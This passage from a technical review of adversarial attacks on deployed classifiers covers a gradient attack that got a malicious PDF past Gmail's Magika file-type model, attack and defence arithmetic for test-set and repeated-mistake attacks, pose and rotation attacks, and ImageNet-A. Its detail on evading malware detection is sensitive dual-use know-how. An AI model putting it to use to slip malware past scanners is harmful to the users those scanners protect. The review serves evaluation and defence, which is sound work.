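| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | – |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that research concentrates on a middle range of query limits that few operators use, and they call for more work on attacks with fewer than 100 queries. The mismatch is real, but the published attacks can still do harm. An attack that needs 1,000 queries also works against classifiers with a higher limit or none, which about 24% of respondents reported (7.4% + 1.1% + 15.6%). These operators could remove much of the risk by setting a limit.

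The figure for white-box access may also understate what attackers can learn. Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) said they take models from third parties and train them further. If such a model is public, an attacker can download it and use it as a surrogate without access to the finished product.

The survey records attackers' opportunities as operators understand them, and Grosse and colleagues warn that the real threat may be greater. Most respondents came from Europe and North America. An evaluator can still ask the team that runs a classifier the same questions about access, then check the answers by trying to get that access from outside.

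### A gradient attack on Gmail's malware defences

The best evidence for taking computed perturbations seriously comes from Gmail. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked it with Google's permission in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. Gmail first checks attachments for known signs of malware. It then identifies each file's type, with help from a neural network called Magika, and sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for something else, the file can go to a scanner that is not built to detect it.

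Magika was open source, and Gmail used the same parameters as the public version, so anyone could mount a white-box attack. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. The attack computes gradients to find the bytes that most influence Magika's answer, tries different values for them, keeps the change that helps most and repeats. When the attack could change any byte, changing five was enough to make Magika misclassify 90% of files.

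Many of those files would no longer have opened. Nasr and colleagues therefore restricted the attack to bytes that can change without affecting what the file does, such as comments in a PDF or file names in a ZIP archive. In tests on seven common formats, changing 13 of these bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time, and with more changes the attack always succeeded.

This success rate counts files that fooled Magika, which is easier than getting malware through Gmail. Nasr and colleagues demonstrated the complete attack with one malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs did not detect. They also had to fool older tools that identify file types. In addition, they had to remove ".pdf" from the file's name, because Gmail appeared to send files with that ending straight to the PDF scanner. Gmail delivered the altered file to a second account that the team controlled. The file still opened correctly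 on a computer running Ubuntu 22, but on other systems the attacker might have to persuade the victim to restore the ending. This single demonstration shows that the attack was possible but does not measure how often it would have worked.

Google could stop the white-box attack by keeping the parameters of its production model private. Attackers could still develop attacks on a surrogate model and transfer them to the hidden one. When the hidden model differed from a single surrogate only in the randomness of its training, changing 10 bytes succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 90% for the white-box attack. Attackers who trained several surrogates did much better. Nasr and colleagues also tried training the private model on attacked files. This lowered its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when the training attacks changed up to 10 bytes, and to below 90% when they changed up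 to 15.

The defence Google adopted scrambles the input with a secret key, using one round of AES encryption, before passing it to the model. The model learns to classify the scrambled bytes, and an attacker without the key has to train surrogates on differently scrambled data. Even an attacker with 512 surrogates needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

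The number of altered bytes is useful for comparing defences, but a malware author has no reason to stop at 50. Nasr and colleagues point out that a file with 100 altered bytes is no more suspicious than one with 10, and that most common binary formats can be modified to hold over 1,000 freely chosen bytes near the start. The defence does not protect against an attacker who obtains the key, and an attacker who can query the production model has better options than transfer.

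The attackers were researchers, several of them employed by Google, so the study does not contradict the finding of Apruzzese and colleagues about criminals. Nasr and colleagues write that there are very few cases of real adversaries using gradients to cause harm. Their work does show that a gradient attack is not always the harder option. Changing a few bytes to mislead Magika takes little work, while hiding malware from a specialised scanner is usually laborious.

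### Why gradient attacks are missing from the record

One explanation is that attackers have easier methods. The phishing samples, the competition and the obvious alterations that video pirates make all support this. A defender who accepts this explanation should test the simple methods first, but should not treat that order as permanent, because each simple method the defender blocks makes the computed ones easier by comparison. At Gmail, specialised scanners had made ordinary evasion laborious, so the component that chose between the scanners was an easier target. The evaluator should repeat the comparison after every major improvement to the system.

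Attackers may also have too little to gain. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, reviewed reported real-world attacks and found the evidence for them limited. They argue that for many threats, attack is so unlikely, or other safeguards so much better, that a robust model is not worth its cost. Their reasoning uses a simple comparison. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy that a robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. Every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model gets attacked inputs wrong only as often as other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

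z = p × A.

If the standard model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate, a loss of at most 0.95 percentage points. This ignores the extra cost of training the robust model.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that all errors are equally harmful, which Raff and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. If an error caused by an attacker is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, the same comparison favours the robust model down to an accuracy of about 86%. A defender who relies on attackers having little incentive therefore needs to estimate what an attacker could gain, and revisit the estimate when the classifier starts to protect something more valuable. In addition, p should include only attacks that the robust model would stop. Resistance to small perturbations may not help against a phisher who designs a completely new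 page.

The most worrying explanation is that gradient attacks happen and nobody recognises them. An incident database contains only what somebody noticed and reported, and a PDF with 13 altered bytes in its comments looks normal to the person who opens it. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how likely they would be to notice an attack, but the answers clustered around the middle of the scale and were too uninformative to use. Even an expert with the altered file may be unable to tell whether the attacker used gradients, because an attacker can run much the same search with random guesses.

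To check for this possibility, a defender has to look beyond the inputs that made the classifier uncertain. A mail service could run a random sample of accepted attachments through every specialised scanner, whatever type each file appeared to be. The sample size limits what a clean result can establish. If 3% of the accepted files were attacks, a random sample of 100 would still contain none about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). Finding nothing in 100 files therefore makes a share above 3% unlikely, provided the scanners would recognise the attacks. If the service accepts a million attachments a day, 3% would be 30,000 malicious files.

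## Searching for mistakes the classifier already makes

An attacker who is free to choose the input can find a classifier's mistakes as easily as a defender can, by randomly sampling ordinary, unaltered inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. This requires no gradients, surrogate model or technical skill. It is also the easiest attack to test, because an evaluator can predict most of the result from the classifier's error rate on clean inputs.

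### The test set attack

Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack and use it to check whether the rules of a robustness test make sense. The usual limit ε permits a change of zero, so the attacker can return the random input unchanged and hope that the model gets it wrong. Every defence they surveyed had some reported error on clean inputs, so all were vulnerable.

An attacker with more than one try proceeds as follows:

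1. Collect inputs that would serve the attacker's purpose if they got through.
2. Submit one of them unaltered and observe the answer.
3. If the classifier is right, discard that input and submit another.
4. Stop at the first mistake.

Let r be the clean error, and suppose that the attacker draws inputs independently from the same source as the test set. Each try fails with probability 1 − r, so n tries all fail with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one mistake is therefore

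1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

Let N be the average number of tries the attacker needs to find a mistake. The first try fails with probability 1 − r, and the attacker must then start over. So N = 1 + (1 − r)N, which gives N = 1/r.

With a clean error of 2%, the attacker needs 50 tries on average to find a mistake. Thirty-five tries give a slightly better than even chance of success, and a 95% chance takes 149.

The evaluator has to measure the error rate r on inputs that this attacker would submit. Suppose a malware detector gets 0.5% of all test files wrong but misses 4% of the malicious ones, because most of the test files are harmless and easy to classify. A malware author would need 200 tries on average at the overall rate, but only 25 at the rate for malicious files. Attackers can also improve on random draws by starting with difficult inputs, such as the photographs in ImageNet-A, which fooled another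 network.

### Repeating one mistake

Once the attacker has found an input that the classifier gets wrong, they can submit it again. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, argues that researchers have neglected this possibility. Developers usually assume that test inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution as the training data. Bounded perturbations change that distribution, while repetition breaks independence because every input after the first mistake is a copy.

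Robust accuracy is an average over randomly drawn starting points, with the worst change applied to each. It does not measure this danger, because an attacker who can choose the starting point needs only one that works.

Suppose the attacker may make m submissions. They spend about 1/r of them finding a mistake and use the rest to repeat it, so the error rate is roughly

(m − 1/r) / m.

A classifier that is right on 98% of ordinary inputs (r = 0.02) is wrong on 99.5% of submissions under this attack when m = 10,000. The search takes 50 submissions on average, and the remaining 9,950 are all errors. Counting the first mistake as well raises the error rate to 99.51%.

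Goodfellow also uses the formula to calculate how accurate a classifier would have to be to hold the error rate to 5% over 10,000 submissions. The search must use up 9,500 of them, so r must be about 1/9,500, or roughly 0.0001. This estimate is too optimistic because the formula treats every search as if it took the average time. That approximation works only when searches are short compared with m, and here they are about as long.

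An exact average avoids the problem. The classifier gets submission number t right only if the attacker has found no mistake in the first t tries, which has probability (1 − r)ᵗ. Averaging over all m submissions gives an error rate of

1 − (1 − r)(1 − (1 − r)ᵐ) / (mr).

| Clean error r | Rough formula, m = 10,000 | Exact average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.001 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.0001 | 0% | 36.8% |
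| 0.00001 | not meaningful | 4.8% |

At r = 0.0001, about 63% of attackers would find a mistake before running out of submissions, and the luckiest would repeat it thousands of times. The rough formula leaves no time for repetition because it uses the average search length, which here equals the length of the whole attack. Keeping the average share of misclassified submissions to 5% requires a clean error rate of about one in 100,000.

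An evaluator would struggle even to confirm such a low error rate. If a classifier makes no mistakes on n random inputs, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its clean error is below about 3/n. Establishing a rate below 0.00001 would therefore take about 300,000 correctly labelled inputs with no errors. Goodfellow suspects that such a low rate is impossible on many tasks anyway, because some inputs are too ambiguous for any classifier to label reliably.

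### When the attacker needs a particular wrong label

In a targeted attack, most mistakes are useless to the attacker because they don't produce the chosen error. Goodfellow suggests a rough adjustment, which is to divide the error rate r by the number of categories k. With r = 0.02 and k = 10, the attacker finds a suitable mistake about once in 500 tries. An attacker who makes 10,000 submissions and repeats that mistake after finding it can still cause the chosen error in about 95% of them.

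With k = 1,000, the same clean error gives one suitable mistake in 50,000 tries, and an attacker with 10,000 submissions has an 18% chance of finding any. Classifiers with so many categories usually make more mistakes, though. Inception-v3, a Google network, misclassifies about 22.5% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 categories, so the rule gives about 4,400 tries. In speech recognition, where each possible sentence counts as a separate label, k is so large that the targeted attack is ineffective even against an undefended model.

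The rule is crude because it spreads the mistakes evenly over all labels. A spam filter has only two labels, and every missed message already gets the one the spammer wants, so dividing by 2 would understate the danger by half.

When a classifier has many labels, some wrong labels can be much easier to obtain than others. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested Inception-v3 on computer-generated pictures of 30 objects in random positions. Across all the objects, the classifier produced 990 of its 1,000 possible labels, so a patient attacker could obtain most labels from at least one object. The team then took each object's 50 most common wrong labels as targets. Random search hit the chosen target in a median of 78% of trials, much more often than if errors were spread evenly across the labels.

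An evaluator can count how often each true category receives each wrong label instead of using the rule. The attacker's r is then the share of usable inputs that receive the label the attacker needs. If that count is zero, the test establishes only an upper bound of 3/n on r.

### Defences against repetition

Goodfellow considers several deliberately simple defences to find out which kind could resist the repeated attack. Adversarial training, which trains a model on perturbed inputs, usually fails to reduce r on ordinary inputs and often increases it. Proofs of robustness within a norm ball have the same limitation, since they apply to a fixed model that still makes some mistakes. Directly reducing r lengthens the search, but the attack still drives the error rate towards 100% if the model stays in use long enough.

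A defender could also make the answers random. At every query, the model would draw a label using probabilities that are fixed for each input. An input that causes a mistake once might then not cause it again. The attacker would respond by trying promising inputs several times and recording how often each one succeeds. They would also have to decide whether to settle for the best input so far or look for a better one.

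Randomness slows the attack, but the attack remains effective in the long run. If the correct label is not the most probable one for some input, its probability cannot exceed 50%, so that input fools the model at least half the time. Randomness gives more protection against a targeted attack. With ten labels, the most probable one may have a probability just over 10%, so an attacker who has found an input for which the target label is the most probable may succeed only about one time in ten.

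A model that can abstain refuses to answer when it is unsure. This turns some mistakes into refusals, so r includes only the wrong answers that remain. If r falls from 0.02 to 0.002, the attacker needs an average of 500 tries to find a mistake instead of 50, but can still repeat it once it is found. A spam filter can handle refusals by putting doubtful messages in the spam folder, but other systems may have to answer.

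Goodfellow proposes a model that changes while it is in use. His example is the memorization defence, in which the classifier remembers every input it has seen and abstains when one is repeated, so an attacker gains nothing by resending a misclassified input. An attacker who keeps sending new inputs causes errors only at the ordinary rate r. Against a classifier with 2% clean error, 10,000 submissions produce about 200 errors, instead of the 9,951 possible with repetition. If the model cannot abstain, it can answer a repeated input with one of the k labels at random, so a targeted attacker succeeds with only 1/k of the copies.

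Goodfellow calls this defence impractical. If two people receive the same legitimate email and both submit it to the filter, the filter would abstain on the second request. An attacker can also evade the defence by adding a little noise to each copy. The defender could refuse near-copies too, but would then have to decide how similar two inputs may be. Systems that detect repeated queries have the same problem.

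Memorization also does not prevent the first mistake. The troll who wants to get any objectionable picture onto the network needs only one to get through, which still takes only about 50 tries. Memorization helps when the harm comes from many submissions of the same input, as in a spam campaign.

A white-box attacker can defeat this defence completely by using a private copy of the model to find many distinct mistakes without the service seeing the search. At an error rate of r = 0.02, finding 10,000 mistakes takes about 500,000 inputs. The attacker then submits each mistake to the service once, and all 10,000 succeed. Goodfellow hopes that future models will change so unpredictably that a stolen copy soon becomes useless, but he presents no such model. He expects a successful defence to combine these changes with other measures, such as limiting queries and asking humans to label inputs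 when activity looks suspicious.

### Whether the number of mistakes matters

The arithmetic helps explain why Goodfellow, unlike his co-authors, cares less about how many mistakes a classifier makes than about how easily attackers can find and reuse them.

Gilmer and colleagues give the single-gradient attack from 2014 as an example of a danger that counting mistakes over the whole input space would miss entirely. The attack's inputs occupy zero volume, just as a line occupies no area, yet most undefended models misclassify them with very high probability. The same paper cites an experiment with synthetic data in which an attacker reliably found errors even though the model's test error was below one in 100 million. A random search would have needed more than 100 million tries on average to find one.

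Suppose a developer halves clean error from 2% to 1%. The average search then takes 100 tries instead of 50. For an attacker who has 10,000 free submissions and keeps repeating the first mistake found, the error rate falls only from 99.5% to 99%, which helps the developer very little. For an attacker who loses an account at every failure, the same change roughly doubles the average number of accounts lost before a success. Goodfellow's view fits the first attacker better, and his co-authors' view fits the second.

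Goodfellow wants developers to choose a model by estimating how often it will face an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce one such comparison, in which a model trained against bounded perturbations was preferable to an ordinary one only if it faced attackers using such perturbations at least 7.1% of the time. To apply this method to the test set attack, developers would first have to decide whether to count a repeated mistake once or every time it occurs, since that decision can matter more than any difference in clean error.

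### Changing the input without gradients

Many attackers who cannot find a suitable natural error can make an obvious change and try again. To illustrate how little skill this takes, Gilmer and colleagues searched Twitter for pictures that had fooled Not Hotdog, a smartphone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. They found ordinary photographs of things such as a granola bar and a traffic cone, as well as staged ones, such as a dachshund in a hot dog costume.

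These pictures show that untrained users can find errors, but not how quickly. People are more likely to post a funny mistake than a correct answer, so there is no record of the failed attempts and no way to calculate a success rate.

The earlier test with random lines across handwritten digits took a median of six queries to find an error, which implies that roughly one line in nine worked if every line had the same chance of causing an error. Gilmer and colleagues add that inverting the brightness of the digits would fool a classifier that had not trained on inverted images.

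To test for such attackers, they recommend measuring ordinary test error on randomly altered inputs, including types of alteration left out of training. A developer who trains and tests on images with added lines learns little about an attacker who inverts the image. This test cannot establish the worst case, but it avoids a common problem in white-box testing, where a defence appears strong only because the attack algorithm got stuck before finding a mistake.

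### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured how much an attacker can lower a classifier's accuracy by rotating and shifting images. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts of about 10% of the image's width or height. They compared five conditions: the unaltered image, one random change, the worst of ten random changes, a 200-step gradient search, and every point on a grid of 775 combinations (5 × 5 shifts and 31 angles).

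| Accuracy of a normally trained network | Digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random change | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Worst of ten random changes | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Gradient search | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst point on the grid | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

Trying ten random combinations of rotation and shift, which requires only the model's predictions, caused more errors than the gradient search on all three datasets. A gradient search takes small steps that increase the model's loss, and with rotations and shifts it often stops where no small step helps, even though a very different angle would fool the model. An evaluator who used only a white-box gradient attack would therefore have overestimated the networks' robustness.

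The ten-try results also show why the formula for fresh inputs does not apply to alterations of a single input. On CIFAR-10, the classifier was still correct on 60.93% of the images after one random rotation and shift. If the tries were independent, it would be correct on all ten for 0.6093¹⁰ of the images, or about 0.7%. The actual figure was 20.13%, because some images are classified correctly under nearly every rotation and shift while others are misclassified under many. An evaluator therefore has to run the full number of tries on each image instead of extrapolating from a single try.

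Cropping does not explain the drop in accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the experiment with networks trained on images with a wide black border, so that rotating or shifting them removed nothing. On CIFAR-10, the grid search still reduced accuracy from 91.81% to 6.55%.

Training against bounded perturbations did not help consistently. On the digits, the accuracy of a network trained to resist l_∞ changes fell to 1.20% on the grid, compared with 26.02% for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, the l_∞-trained network did slightly better than the ordinary one, at 6.02% against 2.80%, but its accuracy on unaltered images was only 80.21%.

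Defences aimed at rotations and shifts worked better. At each training step, the researchers tried ten random changes to an image and trained on the one the network handled worst. To classify an image, they also made several altered copies of it and took the network's most common answer. Together these measures raised accuracy on the grid to 98% for digits, 82% for CIFAR-10 and 56% for ImageNet. An attacker could still choose a kind of change that the training had omitted.

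Newer designs can make classifiers much less vulnerable to shifts alone. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, tested shifts in which pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge. Under the worst whole-pixel shift, the ImageNet accuracy of XCiT-Small, a standard network, fell from 82.0% to 70.9%. The accuracy of a version redesigned to be largely unaffected by shifts fell only from 81.8% to 81.3%, although this version needs more computation. The test included no rotations, so these losses are not comparable with those in the table.

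### Unusual poses

An attacker who can photograph an object may also be able to turn it. Alcorn and colleagues studied this using 3D models of vehicles and other things found in traffic. Inception-v3 correctly recognised 83.23% of pictures showing the objects in common views. When they chose rotations and positions at random, the network recognised only 3.09% of the pictures for the median object.

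That figure exaggerates what an attacker gains, because the random positions included objects far from the camera, which look small and which people might also fail to recognise. A second, more informative experiment started from poses that the network recognised and changed one setting at a time. The smallest change that caused an error was typically about 8 degrees when tipping the object forwards or backwards, 9 degrees when tilting it sideways and 10 degrees when turning it left or right. Moving the object two pixels sideways could also cause an error.

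Poses that Inception-v3 misclassified with high confidence also fooled two other ImageNet classifiers. AlexNet misclassified a median of 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 a median of 99.4%. But AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses, so selecting poses on Inception-v3 added almost nothing to its error rate. A targeted attacker would have gained much less from the transfer, since AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in only 10.1% of cases and ResNet-50 in 27.7%.

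Training on unusual poses protected AlexNet mainly on the objects it had seen. Its error on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but its error on other objects from the same categories was still 89.2%. A developer who tested only the training objects would have greatly overestimated how well the defence worked.

Later networks are more accurate on unusual poses. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, tested 38 networks and found that accuracy dropped by an average of 29.5% compared with upright objects. The best network, which was trained on a very large dataset, dropped by 14.5%.

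Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, gave people and models a choice between two labels for each picture, so guessing would score 50%. With unlimited time, people recognised 98.9% of the rotated objects. The best of five vision-only networks scored 70.1%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general model that accepts both text and images, scored 97.7%. The team had chosen nearly half of the rotated pictures because another network, EfficientNet, misclassified them. On the rotated pictures that EfficientNet got right, the best vision-only network still scored only 82%.

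Models have made similar progress on other alterations. According to *LAION-C* (2025), the best image models now match or slightly exceed people on many artificial distortions, though people still beat every model on the strongest version of a distortion that covers the image with vertical lines. Results from 2017 or 2018 are therefore a poor estimate of a current model's error rate. An evaluator should repeat the tests on the model that will be deployed, using little more than a script that rotates and shifts images and draws lines on them.

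### When the search fails

An attacker who has to use a particular picture, like the harasser, can't search other pictures for one the classifier already gets wrong. Altering the picture can help, but it doesn't always work. In the experiment by Engstrom and colleagues, the network still correctly classified about 41% of the ImageNet photographs it originally got right (31.42 / 75.96) under all 775 rotations and shifts. An attacker who had to use one of those photographs would need a different kind of change.

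Searching is also less likely to succeed when the target label is rare. If one usable input in 50,000 produces that label, an attacker limited to 100 tries has a 0.2% chance of success and has reason to compute a perturbation instead.

Losses from failed attempts discourage the search even when the attacker can submit anything. If the attacker loses c with each failure and continues until the first success, the total loss is c(1/r − 1) on average. At r = 0.02, this is 49c, and the attack is worthwhile only if success is worth more. Lowering r or raising c therefore helps discourage the search.

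Goodfellow contrasts two systems to show how much the difficulty of this search can vary. The first, a detector for faked images, classifies 99% of test images correctly. If it misses 1% of fakes, a propagandist must try about 100 on average to find one that passes. They can upload candidates from anonymous accounts without risk, and many different pictures would damage the same politician. They can then spread the successful fake widely, and people are more likely to believe it because it passed the detector.

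The second system is the checkpoint where an intruder wears patterned glasses to fool a face recognition program. A guard may arrest the intruder after one failed attempt, so a low success rate strongly deters attackers. The deterrent weakens if the program is on sale, because attackers can buy a copy and test faces and glasses in private. A low error rate then only makes it harder for them to find someone with both a suitable face and the skills for the job.

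## Collecting natural images that fool many models

An attacker who loses an account after every failed upload has reason to test photographs on another model first. They can run a public model on their own computer, keep the unaltered photographs it misclassifies, and submit only those to the victim model. This works if the two models make many of the same mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues tested the idea on more than twenty networks with ImageNet-A, their set of 7,500 photographs that fool ResNet-50.

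Adversarial filtration starts with a large pool of images and discards the ones that a chosen model classifies correctly. An evaluator can use it to build a similar test for other classifiers, but the choice of filtering model, image sources and human reviewers affects the score.

### Building ImageNet-A

The team worked in five steps.

1. They kept 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, chosen so that mistakes would be serious. Mixing up two breeds of terrier reveals little about a classifier, but taking a Persian cat for a candle is a plain failure. They left out categories that overlap, such as "bee" and "honeycomb", and common backdrops, such as "valley".
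2. They downloaded photographs from iNaturalist, where users label pictures of animals, from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and through the search engine DuckDuckGo. ImageNet's own test set was too small, since some categories would have had no images left after the first filter.
3. They ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of every image. One network had received extra training on the 200 categories, and the other had trained on all 1,000 but could answer only with the 200. The team discarded an image if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the true category more than 15% confidence.
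4. They allowed each confusion, such as Persian cat and lynx, to appear at most 15 times.
5. Graduate students memorised the categories and spent several months picking clear images that showed only one of them.

The dragonfly category shows how much each step removes.

| Stage | Dragonfly images left |
|---|---|
| Download from iNaturalist | 81,413 |
| ResNet-50 filter | 8,925 |
| Cap on repeated confusions | 1,452 |
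| Human selection | 80 |

About 11% of the downloads passed the filter. An attacker doesn't need a varied collection and can skip the cap, so nine downloads yield roughly one candidate. The attacker still has to check each candidate for blur or a wrong label. The students could have picked hundreds more photographs with more time, so the final 80 does not measure how rare such photographs are.

If the cap allowed at most 15 dragonflies on the shortlist to share a wrong label, the 1,452 images had at least 97 different wrong labels (1,452 / 15 ≈ 96.8). In a targeted attack, an attacker who wants one particular wrong label would therefore have a fair chance of finding an image that the filtering network gives that label. The victim model may still label the image differently, as usually happened when Alcorn and colleagues transferred unusual poses between networks.

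### How well the mistakes transfer

Hendrycks and colleagues confirm in the final version of their paper (2021) that DenseNet-121's accuracy on the filtered images is about 2%. Filtering therefore raises the error rate r from the usual 10% or less on standard images to about 98%. The attacker now needs barely more than one submission on average, instead of ten or more, because nearly all the failures happen on the attacker's own computer.

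Part of this difference may come from the image sources. ImageNet's test images tend to be simple close-ups, and photographs from iNaturalist or Flickr may be harder even before filtering. Hendrycks and colleagues measured the gap with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features that a network extracts from two collections. The distance was about 50 between ImageNet-A and ImageNet's validation images, and about 1 between ImageNet's validation and test images, but the larger distance reflects both the change of source and the filtering. The dragonfly counts suggest that filtering matters more, since 89% of the downloads were too easy for the networks. An evaluator who builds such a set can separate the two effects by also running the victim model on a random sample of the unfiltered pool.

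Basart, who helped build the dataset, concludes in his dissertation that these shared errors make gradient perturbations unnecessary for black-box attacks. This is true at most for attackers who accept any error on any picture, and they don't need transfer as strict as he defines it, with an unseen model doing about as badly as the model used for filtering. DeiT-base, the most accurate network Hendrycks and colleagues tested, arguably fails this definition because it classified 28.2% of the images correctly, but such an attacker would still succeed with the other 71.8%.

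Evaluators of spam filters and other text classifiers should not assume that errors transfer at the same rates. Hendrycks and colleagues cite work on language tasks in which BERT's errors did not reliably transfer even to GPT-1, a weaker model. Filtering a text dataset also usually removes only the easiest examples, while the ImageNet-A filter kept only the hardest.

### What training and architecture changed

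To see what might help, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50, not used for the filtering, and compared it with modified versions and other designs.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| New ResNet-50 | 2.17% |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 1.68% |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix augmentation | 7.3% |
| ResNet-50 with about 14 million training images | 11.41% |
| ResNet-152 (more layers) | 6.05% |
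| Res2Net-50 (redesigned layers) | 14.59% |
| Res2Net-152 (both changes) | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base (vision transformer) | 28.2% |

Adversarial training reduced the number of correct answers by about 37 out of 7,500. That drop is too small to show that adversarial training makes networks more vulnerable to natural errors, but it clearly did not help. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier version of this study, the 2019 preprint, for a slight improvement from adversarial training, so anyone quoting the result should use the published version.

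Perturbed training images can be useful under a different training scheme, AdvProp, which adds them to the ordinary examples. According to Li and colleagues, it raised the accuracy of a larger network, EfficientNet-B7, from 38.09% to 44.70%. A developer who knows only that the training included perturbations therefore cannot predict the effect on natural errors.

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the images. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, was the best of six such methods. Replacing textures with those of paintings greatly improves accuracy on artificially corrupted images, but it added only 0.13 percentage points on the collected natural images.

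More training images helped only in some cases. Pre-training on about 14 million labelled photographs raised accuracy by 9.24 points, but pre-training on a large collection of scenes lowered it to 1.56%. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained the new ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A, which gave it 6,000 images that a network had misclassified, and it still got less than 2% of the remaining images right.

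Changes of architecture produced the largest gains. DeiT-base is a vision transformer. Unlike the other networks in the table, it does not use convolutions, which are small filters that slide across the image. The architecture may not account for all of DeiT-base's gain, because the DeiT networks also trained with Mixup, an augmentation method that had added about 4 points to ResNet-50.

### Background, texture and shape

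Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate images and found several recurring failures. Networks often label an object by what usually surrounds it, associating wood with nails, snow with shovels, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. They also rely heavily on colour and texture. One network confidently labelled a picture as a banana, but classified it correctly after its colours were changed. Networks also generalise too broadly from shapes, labelling thin radiating lines as a harvestman (a long-legged relative of spiders) and circles as tricycles. In pictures of a swimming alligator, the predicted label switched between cliff, lynx and fox squirrel.

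Li and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions that contribute most to a prediction, to check the role of the background in 100 randomly chosen ImageNet-A images. In about 70% of the images that a ResNeXt-50 got wrong, the highlighted regions did not overlap with the object at all. The team judged the overlap by eye, and Grad-CAM only approximates what a network uses, but the result fits the examples.

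An attacker could use these patterns instead of searching for old photographs. Someone who can choose where to photograph an object can try backgrounds that a public model associates with something harmless. An evaluator can run the same test by photographing a few prohibited objects in many places.

### Confident answers about unknown objects

A companion set, ImageNet-O, tests whether low confidence can reveal that an image shows none of the classifier's categories. Hendrycks and colleagues took images from outside the 1,000 categories that ImageNet classifiers learn and kept 2,000 that ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of those categories. They measured how well a network's confidence separated these images from ordinary ones by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is about 16.67% for random guessing and 100% for perfect separation. DenseNet-121 scored 16.11%, and DeiT-base,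 the best network, scored 24.8%. A defence that abstains only when confidence is low would offer little protection against an attacker who submits such images.

### Small objects and busy backgrounds

ImageNet-A may partly measure whether a network can find an object rather than recognise it. Li and colleagues asked ten volunteers to draw a box around the object in each image, then ran the networks on only the contents of the box. Accuracy rose from 5.85% to 34.80% for ResNeXt-101, and from 44.73% to 59.63% for EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp. Many of the objects were small. In 41% of the images they kept (3,020 of 7,373), the object spanned at most a quarter of the picture's width and at most a quarter of its height.

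Cropping removes the background and enlarges the object, so Li and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. They first ran the original ResNet-50, which gets every uncropped image wrong, on crops that kept the object at about its original size. It classified 16.94% correctly. Enlarging the crops to the standard size raised this to 25.17%. They attribute the first gain mainly to removing the background, but this probably overstates the background's role, because the filter had selected these photographs for fooling ResNet-50 and almost any change to them would produce some correct answers. The result for ResNeXt-101, which was not used in the filtering, is better evidence that cropping helps.

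*ImageNet-Hard* (2023) extends this argument with an experiment on zooming. With the best possible zoom for each image, earlier difficult sets still challenge networks trained on ImageNet but no longer challenge models such as CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures on the web. The paper introduces a new set of images that a large CLIP model misclassifies in all 324 attempts at different zooms.

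Giving a model credit for its best zoom is generous, because in deployment there is no correct label to pick out the right answer from the 324. A program that guessed at random among 1,000 labels, independently at each zoom, would be right at least once for 1 − 0.999³²⁴ ≈ 28% of images. The zoom results show that many of the pictures contain enough information for a correct answer, but they don't show that a real system would give that answer.

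An automatic system can provide some of the benefit of hand-drawn boxes. Li and colleagues used an object detector to propose regions of the picture and EfficientNet-B7 to classify each one, which raised accuracy from 38.09% to 45.74%. An evaluator can check whether a deployed classifier would benefit by cropping the images it gets wrong. If it labels most of the crops correctly, adding a detector may work better than retraining.

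An attacker does not care whether a picture gets through because the object is small or because it has an odd shape, as long as the picture remains useful. A troll gains little from a prohibited image whose offensive part is too small to notice, so human reviewers should judge whether each image would still serve the attacker's purpose.

Small objects and busy backgrounds do not explain every error. Li and colleagues built a smaller set, ImageNet-A-Plus, from 3,286 images in which the object fills about as much of the picture as it does in ImageNet. The best network they tested got 49.57% right. Two people who had practised on the categories got 79.5% and 76.7% right on a sample of 600 images.

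### The bias of filtering with one model

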